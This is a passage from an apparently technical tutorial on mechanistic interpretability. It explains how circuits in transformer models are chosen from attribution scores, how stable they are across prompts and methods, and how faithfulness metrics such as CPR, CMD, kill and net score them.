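Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues base the final ranking on the sum of the gradients recorded during training, not on the trained scores. Adam moves each score by a similar amount per step, so a head with a small but steady effect can end up with the same score as one with a large effect. Before summing, they scale each step's gradients to a common length so that the early steps with large sets do not dominate. They also cap each contribution at three times the head's typical size, which prevents one lucky draw from deciding the ranking. If a head's scaled gradients were 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, the cap would reduce the last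 to 0.03 and the total from 0.53 to 0.06. They acknowledge that these are engineering choices that do not follow from the causal quantities they define.

The number of model runs is steps × sets per step × prompt pairs per step. Unlike in exact patching, it does not depend on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner trained in 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, against 97 minutes for exact patching of all heads. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, which have fewer heads (144 and 448), training took two to eight times as long as exact patching.

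The training times also exclude the search for settings. The user has to choose the sequence of set sizes, the number of steps and prompt pairs, whether to optimise removal alone or restoration as well, and how many downstream components to pin as witnesses. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues did 572 runs over three models and five tasks, including 150 repeats with different random seeds, then chose one default configuration for each model. A user with one of these models can start from its default, but a new model may need another search.

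The search provides some evidence that training on shrinking sets of heads helps. According to a statistical model fitted to the runs, training on single heads throughout would lower faithfulness, necessity and specificity on all three models. Each of these nine estimated effects is smaller than one standard deviation, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established. Optimising removal alone did at least as well as combining it with restoration.

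## Choosing a circuit from the scores and checking its stability

An attribution method scores a network's components, and the researcher then has to decide which ones to include in the circuit. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, treat scoring and selection as separate stages of circuit discovery. In the open competition they report on, which used the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, one of the three teams searching for circuits worked mainly on selection. Different selection rules can produce very different circuits from the same scores. Even with a fixed rule, a different sample of prompts can change the circuit.

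### Signed and absolute scores

The simplest rule takes the n edges with the highest scores, but the researcher must decide whether a large negative score counts as high. Suppose a small linear network has an input, two nodes A and B, and an output, joined by five edges. Each score below is the edge's removal effect, so it is positive if the edge helps the right answer. (The EAP formula given earlier has the opposite sign.)

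| Edge | Score | Rank by signed score | Rank by absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| input → A | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| input → B | −0.3 | 3 | 5 |
| A → B | −1.2 | 4 | 3 |
| B → output | −1.5 | 5 | 2 |

Node A adds 2.0 to the logit difference directly. It also activates B, which lowers the logit difference, so the edge from the input to A has a net effect of only 0.8. The full network's logit difference is 0.5 higher on the original prompt than on the counterfactual. The next table shows how much of this increase appears when the network keeps only the top n edges and all others carry counterfactual values.

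| Edges kept | Signed selection | Absolute selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Signed selection needs only two edges to find the path through A. Because this circuit leaves out B, it favours the right answer four times as strongly as the full network does. Absolute selection needs four edges to produce any result, but its result of 0.8 is closer to the full network's 0.5.

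The signed circuit therefore shows how the network can produce the right answer, but explaining why the network is often unsure, or sometimes wrong, requires a circuit that includes B.

### Edges that lead nowhere

Taking the top n edges ignores how they connect. The signed circuit with four edges includes both edges into B but not the edge from B to the output, so those two edges have no effect on the output. The absolute circuit with three edges reaches the output, but none of its edges starts at the input, so no information about the original prompt gets in.

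A common clean-up step removes every edge that is not on a path from the input to the output. It reduces the signed circuit from four edges to two and the absolute circuit from three edges to none. A circuit can therefore have far fewer than the n edges the researcher asked for, which matters when comparing methods at equal size.

Greedy construction starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every edge therefore has a route to the output, but not necessarily one from the input. In the example, greedy selection by absolute score picks the same three useless edges as before.

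Poorly connected circuits may perform badly in real models. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task in the Pythia models, taking the same number of edges from each method. In the larger models, the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15%. Across the five models, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to keep half of the accuracy. They point out that choosing edges independently can give disconnected sets. Inaccurate scores could also contribute to the gap, and this comparison does not separate the two causes.

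### Integer linear programming

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced greedy construction with integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges together. In a typical program of this kind, each edge e has a variable x_e that is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 otherwise. If s_e is the edge's score, a solver maximises

Σ s_e x_e, subject to Σ x_e ≤ n

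For every chosen edge from u to v, the circuit must also include an edge out of v, unless v is the output, and an edge into u, unless u is the input. A transformer's graph has no loops, so these conditions place every chosen edge on a path from the input to the output.

With absolute scores and n = 3, the solver chooses the path from the input through A and B to the output, whose scores total 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The path through A alone totals 2.8. The chosen circuit is connected, but it omits the highest-scoring edge and lowers the logit difference by 1.2. The total is misleading because it counts the influence flowing through B once at every edge along the path. Integer programming finds the best circuit for the stated objective, but a sum of edge scores only roughly approximates what the circuit does.

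Another entry in the competition, Isolating Path Effects, scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its circuits are connected by design, but a network has far more paths than edges.

### Dropping unstable edges and mixing the two rules

Nikankin and colleagues also noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. They used bootstrapping to find such edges. They made many new datasets of the same size as the original by drawing prompts from it at random with replacement, computed the scores on each, and discarded edges whose scores did not have a consistent sign.

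For example, suppose two edges have these scores on four prompts:

| Edge | Scores on the four prompts | Mean | Resamples with a negative mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Q | 3.0, −0.8, −0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 28% |

Ranking by the mean treats P and Q alike, although Q's mean depends on a single prompt. The filter would keep P and drop Q, which is sensible if the 3.0 is an accident of that prompt. But if the prompt represents a type of sentence that the model handles differently, the filter removes a real part of the behaviour. Checking whether the prompts with large scores share a template or some other feature can help distinguish these cases.

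Their third change was to mix signed and absolute selection. The researcher reserves a fixed proportion of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value. A ten-edge circuit with a proportion of 0.6 contains the six edges with the highest positive scores and the four remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. A proportion of 1 gives signed selection and 0 gives absolute selection. The right setting depends on how much the researcher wants to include components that oppose the answer.

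Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent edges and mixing the two rules act as regularisation, making a circuit behave more like the whole model. That is plausible, but they report results only for all three changes together, so we can't tell from those results how much each one contributes.

### Combining several methods

In a separate paper with the same main title, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, a different team (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from EAP and from the input and activation forms of EAP-IG. They tried the mean, a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum of each edge's scores, and the mean worked best.

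Averaging scores across methods helps most when the methods make different mistakes. If three methods have independent errors of equal size, their mean has an error about 42% smaller than that of a single method. The three methods here all multiply the same activation difference by some version of the gradient, so their errors are probably correlated and the benefit should be smaller. The scores also need to be on similar scales, or the ranking will mostly reflect the method with the largest scores.

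Mondorf and colleagues also used gradient scores to initialise Edge Pruning. They set each edge's initial log α from its score in the input form of EAP-IG, so high-scoring edges start with a better chance of being kept. Training then corrects these values and takes less time than from a neutral start. But a bad initial score can be hard to correct, because masks clipped to 0 receive no gradient from the behaviour.

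Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores, including those from the warm-started masks. It had the highest CPR in the competition on most of the tasks they entered, while the entry by Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the methods equally is naive, and that they do not know whether the gains extend to other models or benchmarks.

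### How much the circuit changes with the prompts

A score computed on a set of prompts is an estimate of the score over the wider population of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much these estimates vary. They first measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, which approximates the effect using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the gradient approximation adds variation of its own.

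An average score can still be useful when an edge's scores vary widely across prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to separate a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank two edges whose true effects differ by 5%. When many edges score close to the threshold, small errors determine which of them are included in the circuit.

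Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples for the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The researchers also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

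| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly drawn dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the rows are difficult to compare. The third row leaves out subject–verb agreement, for which they wrote no paraphrases. Bootstrapping is meant to imitate the differences between fresh samples of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar if sampling noise is the only cause. The gap between them suggests that the set-ups differ in some other way.

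Changing the method's settings could affect the circuit more than changing the prompts. Two versions of EAP-IG were run on Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model. They differed in whether they used the sum or the median over prompts, and mean or counterfactual ablation. One found a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, although their circuit errors were almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.20.

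The IOI results for that model are less informative about whether it has several valid circuits. Two of its circuits, with six and nine edges, shared one edge, but both failed, each disagreeing with the full model on 69% of prompts. On subject–verb agreement, some settings gave nearly identical circuits that were wrong about 73% to 75% of the time. A method can therefore be stable because it repeats the same mistake, so overlap is only worth reporting alongside a measure of how well the circuits work.

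When Méloux and colleagues replaced the counterfactual prompt with random noise added to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. The Llama circuits were generally less stable than those of GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

### Consistency across single prompts

Resampling shows whether the average over a dataset is stable, but not whether the model uses the same components on each prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components in at least half of these single-prompt circuits.

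A median of 88.6% of each prompt's EAP-IG circuit belonged to the task's circuit when the components were heads and MLP blocks, compared with 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A neuron circuit found from dataset averages might still be stable under resampling, but it would describe few prompts well.

The consistent circuits of heads and MLP blocks were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

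Part of the explanation is that EAP-IG gave high scores to MLP blocks on every task. These blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. The base version, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains 23 components. If all 23 were MLP blocks, the circuits for any two tasks would share at least 20. High consistency would then reflect components that the model needs for almost any text. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six task circuits were MLP blocks.

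Some components seem to belong to one task. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, but 25% on the other tasks. No other task's exclusive components had such a specific effect.

The choice of attribution method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Resampling prompts with a single method would not reveal this disagreement between methods.

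### Looking for what paraphrases have in common

If much of the variation comes from wording, a scoring method could try to remove it before selection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose spectral circuit analysis, which scores components by the gradients that different prompts for a task have in common. It uses no counterfactual prompts and works in three steps:

1. Take 100 instances of a task and write five paraphrases of each. For every instance, average the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights over the paraphrases.
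2. Treat the attention heads in each layer as one block and the MLP weights as another. Within each block, use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the 100 averaged gradients, and keep the fewest directions that cover 95% of their squared length.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by a measure of how well the block's gradients agree across instances.

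For example, suppose two heads have one weight each, and the gradients for two instances are (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). The first direction, (1, 0), accounts for 18 of the total squared length of 18.5, or 97%. The method therefore keeps only that direction and gives the first head the whole share. The second head's gradient cancels between instances, so the method treats it as noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested stability by varying the number of paraphrases between two and 15, with three random seeds for each setting. They measured how highly the method ranked the 26 heads of the IOI circuit found by hand, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.18 for a random one. The mean stayed between 0.65 and 0.68. This is encouraging, but the test does not directly measure overlap between the top-ranked heads, because two rankings can have the same average precision with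 different heads at the top.

A stable ranking is also not necessarily the most accurate. On the same 26 heads, spectral analysis had an average precision of 0.69, while EAP and its variants had 0.86 to 0.89. Spectral analysis identified late heads such as the Name Movers well but missed many of the earlier heads that detect repetition. In tests that swapped the activations of top-ranked heads, it did about as well as EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, it matched EAP closely on six of 12 tasks and was slower to find the important heads on several others.

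The method also still requires the experimenter to choose a contrast. The task loss compares a correct answer with an alternative, as the logit difference does, so the experimenter specifies the contrast through the answers instead of the prompts.

### Error, redundancy or several valid descriptions

Two circuits for the same behaviour might differ because the scores are noisy, because the circuits use separate routes that do the same work, or because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. There may also be no single correct circuit.

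The last possibility is non-identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation fits the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of a simple logical function. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests. More data would not help, because they had already listed all the candidates and more than one passed.

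Stricter criteria can rule out some candidate circuits. For the OR gate, only the circuit with both components preserves the output when kept and removes it when ablated. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues likewise point to a framework that requires circuits to meet several complementary criteria.

But adding criteria doesn't always leave one circuit. In the earlier nested example, max(min(a, b), min(c, d)), any three of the four components pass both tests, because they include one complete pair, which preserves the output, and ablating them breaks both pairs. No two-component circuit passes, so four circuits tie for smallest. Choosing all four components gives a unique answer, but drops the requirement that the circuit be as small as possible.

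A second reply is that unstable results do not prove non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues make this distinction themselves in their variance analysis. Some of the instability may come from small samples or poor gradient estimates, both of which researchers can improve.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a good test of these explanations in larger models. In their task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, some other words, and then the first five words again, after which it should repeat the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that followed natural frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

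The circuits differed but worked almost equally well on one another's data. In the largest model, circuits from two datasets in the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, close to the 0.366 for circuits from different bands. In each model, a circuit tested on another dataset from its own band kept, on average, 99% to 102% of its original accuracy. In 69 of the 75 cases, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero. Like the four circuits in the nested example, these overlap only partly, but most are sufficient for much of the behaviour and necessary for it.

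Edges that appeared in only one condition did not seem to be specific to it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions, the accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition where ACDC had found them. About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of the three datasets. This suggests that the model has interchangeable routes, and that small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

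The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy a word under one cue and answer from memory under another, then confirmed by ablation that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. The same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

In the largest Pythia model, however, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, but a second task did not show the same pattern. Replacing activations with averages instead of counterfactual values also lowered the transfer of band-specific edges in that model from 97% to 66%, although the edges' remaining advantage on their own band was not statistically significant.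 The experiments do not rule out differences at particular token positions or in features within a component.

Whether it matters that several circuits are valid depends on what they are used for. Any one of them may be enough to show how the model can produce an answer. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about all of them, because ablating one may leave another intact. In either case, finding one circuit does not justify claiming that it is the only one.

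### A procedure for checking stability

The following checks cover the main sources of variation. They take little extra compute for gradient methods, because the experimenter can save each prompt's scores and re-average them for each resample. Mask learning needs a new training run for each resample.

1. Fix the circuit size, the selection rule and the ablation method in advance. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, and select a circuit from each.
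2. Repeat the search with new names, new sentence templates and freshly generated datasets. Test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others, since low overlap with good transfer suggests interchangeable routes, while poor transfer suggests different mechanisms or a circuit that fits its own prompts too closely.
3. Change the random seed wherever the method uses one, and try neighbouring settings and at least one other attribution method. If overlap increases with more prompts, sampling noise was part of the problem.
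4. Report the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, together with the mean and spread of their faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 under bootstrapping as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Give the overlap expected by chance as well, which is about 0.1 for two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144.
5. Report how often each component was selected, and test a circuit made of those that appeared in most runs. Requiring a component to appear in every run can be too strict. In the largest Pythia model, edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

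## Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is the main evidence that a circuit explains a behaviour, and the basis of most comparisons between attribution methods.

### Faithfulness as a ratio

Let m be the average logit difference over a set of prompts. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

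f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is measured on the full network and m(∅) on the empty circuit, which is the network with every component ablated. If the ablation uses counterfactual values, the empty circuit behaves like the network on the counterfactual prompt. In the earlier invented example, m(N) is 3.5 and m(∅) is −3.4, so the denominator is 6.9.

| Logit difference of the circuit | Faithfulness | Meaning |
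|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | the same average preference for "Mary" as the full model |
| 1.8 | 0.75 | three quarters of the way from the ablated model to the full one |
| −3.4 | 0 | no better than ablating everything |
| 5.0 | 1.22 | a stronger preference for "Mary" than the full model has |
| −4.0 | −0.09 | a stronger preference for "John" than the ablated model has |

A faithfulness above 1, called overshoot, usually means that the circuit omits components that work against the right answer. Faithfulness can fall below 0 when the circuit keeps those components but omits the ones that outweigh them. Both happen in the five-edge network from the previous section, where faithfulness is 2.0/0.5 = 4 for the path through A alone and −1.2/0.5 = −2.4 for the path through A and B. A faithfulness of exactly 1 does not prove that the circuit works as the model does, because the effects of omitted helpful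 and harmful components may cancel.

Some studies leave out m(∅) and report the plain ratio m(C)/m(N). A circuit with a logit difference of 1.8 then scores 0.51 instead of 0.75. The two versions give nearly the same score when the ablated model gives both names about the same logit, as it probably does when the replacement values come from sentences with three unrelated names. With the plain ratio, a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

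### How far the score moves with the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, or about 3.1 out of 3.56. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit again while varying the details of the test. They list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
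- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of an activation
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to remove information from a run on the original prompt or restore it in a run on the counterfactual
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

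Some of these choices make a test easier to pass. If the experimenter restores the circuit's activations in a run on the counterfactual prompt, information about the original prompt can leave the circuit and reach the output through components outside it. Ablating everything outside the circuit blocks those routes, so the circuit must produce the behaviour without help from other components.

The table shows how the IOI score changed. Some of the sizes come from the paper's accompanying forum post, also called *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*.

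| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | rises from 87% to nearly 150% |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of means | falls |
| Ignore token positions | falls |
| Average over more prompts to compute the mean activations | rises |
| Use only prompts that name the repeated person first | higher than for the other name order |
| Average the prompts' percentages instead of dividing the averages | rises substantially |

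The change from ablating nodes to ablating edges is the most troubling, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a graph with specific edges. Their test ablated the heads outside the circuit but kept every connection among the heads inside it, including some missing from the graph, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the circuit overshot the full model's score. The set of heads is therefore more faithful than the published graph.

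The number of prompts used to compute the mean activations also affects the score. The forum post reports that a mean over only about four prompts reproduces the 87%. According to the post, this happens because an average over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names, whereas an average over a larger sample only removes information.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing, which can change the score substantially. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.0/2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Arora and colleagues write faithfulness as an average of ratios, while Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues write it as a ratio of averages. Both groups use MIB's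 evaluation settings or code for their benchmark results, so this may be only a difference of notation.

Scores for individual prompts vary widely even under a fixed test. Some exceeded 10,000%, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, reached about 50 percentage points. The most extreme scores probably occur when the full model hardly prefers either name, which makes the denominator close to zero. Small denominators are less likely to explain the wide interquartile range. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the mean.

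Two other circuits were just as sensitive. The Docstring circuit had seemed slightly better than its full model, ranking the right answer first on 58% of prompts against the model's 56%. Treating token positions separately caused a large drop in its score, which suggests that the components do important work at positions the circuit leaves out. For the IOI circuit, ignoring token positions had lowered the score, so we can't correct for this choice by assuming that it always shifts scores in the same direction.

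Pythia-2.8B uses the other circuit to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit did well when mean activations replaced everything outside it, but its accuracy fell to zero when the replacements came from a prompt about another athlete. Part of the reason is that the lowest score to expect differs between the two tests. With every component set to its mean, the model guesses and is right about a third of the time, whereas with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it names that sport and is always wrong. The original work aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the zero accuracy does not refute it.

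Miller and colleagues conclude from these results that the ablation partly defines the task, which is a narrower claim than that faithfulness is unreliable. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to work out both that a name is needed and which name. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name is needed, so the circuit only has to select the right one. A reader of the forum post objected that a mean over ordinary web text would remove that information just as zero ablation does, and the reply conceded that the wording had been imprecise. The choice of reference prompts therefore matters as much as the choice between zero and mean ablation.

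The claim under test settles some choices about how to ablate. If a researcher claims that a circuit consists of particular edges at particular positions, the test should ablate all other edges and positions. Other choices often have no clearly right answer, such as whether to replace an activation with its mean over many prompts or with its value on a single prompt. A comparison between methods should therefore use the same set-up for all of them, and its result may not hold under a different one.

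### CPR and CMD

A circuit's score also depends on its size, since the full network always has a faithfulness of 1. To compare methods, Mueller and colleagues take circuits of many sizes from each method and plot faithfulness against size. They also separate two aims that earlier studies had mixed. One is to find the components that help the model do the task, and the other is to find every component that affects the task, for better or worse. For the helpful components they use the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve, where higher is better. For all influential components they use the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better:

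CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the share of the network's edges in the circuit. In practice, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, which as percentages of the edges are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. They join the points with straight lines, so if p₁ to p₁₀ are the sizes written as fractions,

CPR ≈ Σ ½ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ) (f(pᵢ) + f(pᵢ₊₁))

and CMD is the same sum with |1 − f| in place of f. At size 1 the circuit is the full network, so Arad and colleagues asked the teams in their competition for only nine circuits.

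The two measures are closely related. Let S be the area by which the curve falls short of 1, and O the area by which it overshoots. Since the sizes run from 0.001 to 1,

CPR = 0.999 − S + O

CMD = S + O

If no curve exceeds 1, O is zero, and CPR and CMD rank methods in the same order. They can disagree only when a curve rises above 1, because this overshoot raises CPR but worsens CMD.

The formulas also imply that one set of circuits cannot have a CPR greater than 0.999 + CMD. Some published scores exceed this limit. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, Arad and colleagues list the input form of EAP-IG with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The two numbers must describe different circuits, presumably chosen by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD. A method can therefore score well on both metrics without finding one set of circuits that does.

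For a real network, nobody knows the best or worst possible value of either measure, so a score is mainly useful for comparing methods. If a network was built around a known circuit, one can instead check how many of the right edges a method recovers. To give a sense of scale, a useless ranking whose faithfulness stays at 0 until half the edges are in, then rises linearly to 1, has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measured CMD values between 0.68 and 0.75 for random rankings.

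### The weighted edge count

To compare circuits made of edges, nodes and neurons, Mueller and colleagues convert every size to edges, as described earlier. They call the result the weighted edge count. If N_u is the set of neurons in node u and N_C the set of neurons in the circuit, the count is

|C| = Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎∈C |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

Dividing this sum by the number of edges in the network gives k. In a circuit chosen edge by edge, every fraction is 1, so the sum is the number of edges in the circuit.

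Because a node counts as all its outgoing edges, early nodes add the most edges to a circuit. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer sends its output to the MLP block of its own layer, to 37 inputs in each of the 11 later layers (three for each of 12 heads, and one for the MLP block) and to the final output. That is 1 + 11 × 37 + 1 = 409 edges, or 1.3% of the network's 32,491, so even one such head is too large for any of the four smallest circuits. The Name Mover Head L9H9 has 76 outgoing edges and first fits at size 0.005, while a head in the last layer has only two. Mueller and colleagues think the number of edges each node adds is the likely reason circuits of whole nodes score poorly in their results.

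Arora and colleagues instead give a formula in which size is a share of all components, and the resulting number of components is rounded down. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes including the input, so the circuit would be empty at sizes 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, and would contain one node at 0.01. Two scores for node circuits are therefore comparable only if size is counted the same way for both.

### Compactness

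Arora and colleagues object to CPR for two reasons, although their own method scores well on it. Logit difference has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others. The sizes are also close together at the small end of the scale, where they cover almost no area under the curve, so large circuits determine most of the score.

Their alternative, compactness, starts from the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual answer. They call this share interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Compactness is its average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale:

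compactness = Σ ½ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) (IIA(kᵢ) + IIA(kᵢ₊₁)) / (log kₙ − log k₁)

On this scale, the steps from 0.001 to 0.002 and from 0.5 to 1 each make up 10% of the range, whereas on CPR's linear scale they make up 0.1% and 50%. If every circuit smaller than the full model gets every prompt wrong, and the full model gets every prompt right, the compactness is only 0.05.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so overshoot does not add to the score. But accuracy also hides partial progress. In the running example, a circuit that raises the logit difference from −3.4 to −0.1 on every prompt has an accuracy of 0, while one that raises it to 0.1 has an accuracy of 1. Their faithfulness is almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.51. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that logit differences can reveal effects too small to change the answer.

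### Necessity and specificity

None of these measures shows whether the model needs the circuit. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model free to respond. They call the resulting measure of necessity "kill". With a subscript for the set of components ablated, the two tests are:

faithfulness = (Y_outside − Y_all) / (Y_none − Y_all)

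kill = (Y_none − Y_circuit) / (Y_none − Y_all)

A kill of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the candidate components. If the effects of components were additive, faithfulness and kill would be equal. For the OR gate discussed earlier, a circuit with only one of the two components has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0. For the AND gate, these values are reversed.

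The two measures also differ for the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The ablation results from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* given earlier imply a kill of 4.75/3.68 = 1.29 and a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61. Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, but the circuit alone recovers only about three fifths of it.

A high kill can also come from damaging something that every task depends on. To test for this, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ablate the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and calculate a measure of specificity called "net":

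net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

Suppose a circuit's kill is 1.3 on its own task and 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 on four others. Its net is 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0)/4 = 0.8. The kill on its own task is capped at 1, so extra damage there does not raise the net. The −0.2 counts as 0, so improving one task cannot offset harm to another. The net is negative if the circuit does more damage, on average, to the other tasks than to its own.

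Net depends heavily on the choice of other tasks. A circuit for addition would probably look specific when compared with IOI, and much less so when compared with subtraction. Net also depends on which components are candidates. In GPT-2 small, replacing the output of the first MLP block alone removed the model's performance on every task, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues left MLP blocks out of kill and net, and their scores measure the specificity of attention heads only.

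### The circuit recognition score

Faithfulness, kill and net all give a curve over circuit sizes. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues summarise each curve by a circuit recognition score (CRS), based on measures from document search and drug screening that give most credit for good results near the top of a list. For a curve h measured at sizes ℓ₁ to ℓ_J,

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ is the spacing between sizes around ℓⱼ on a logarithmic scale. For every size except the first and last, it is half the distance between the size's two neighbours, (log ℓⱼ₊₁ − log ℓⱼ₋₁)/2. For the first and last, it is the full distance to the only neighbour.

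For faithfulness, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use MIB's ten circuit sizes, weighted nearly equally. For kill and net, they mostly use circuits of 1 to 25 heads, with very uneven weights. The circuit containing only the top head accounts for 19% of the score, and the two-head circuit for another 15%. One mistake at the top of a ranking can therefore lower a method's score a lot, even if the first ten heads are the right ones.

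The cap at 1 also hides some differences. A curve that is 1 at every size and a curve that is 5 at every size both have a CRS of 1, although only the first matches the model. The cap applies after averaging over prompts, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 3 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest also gets full credit.

### Two curves on the same ten sizes

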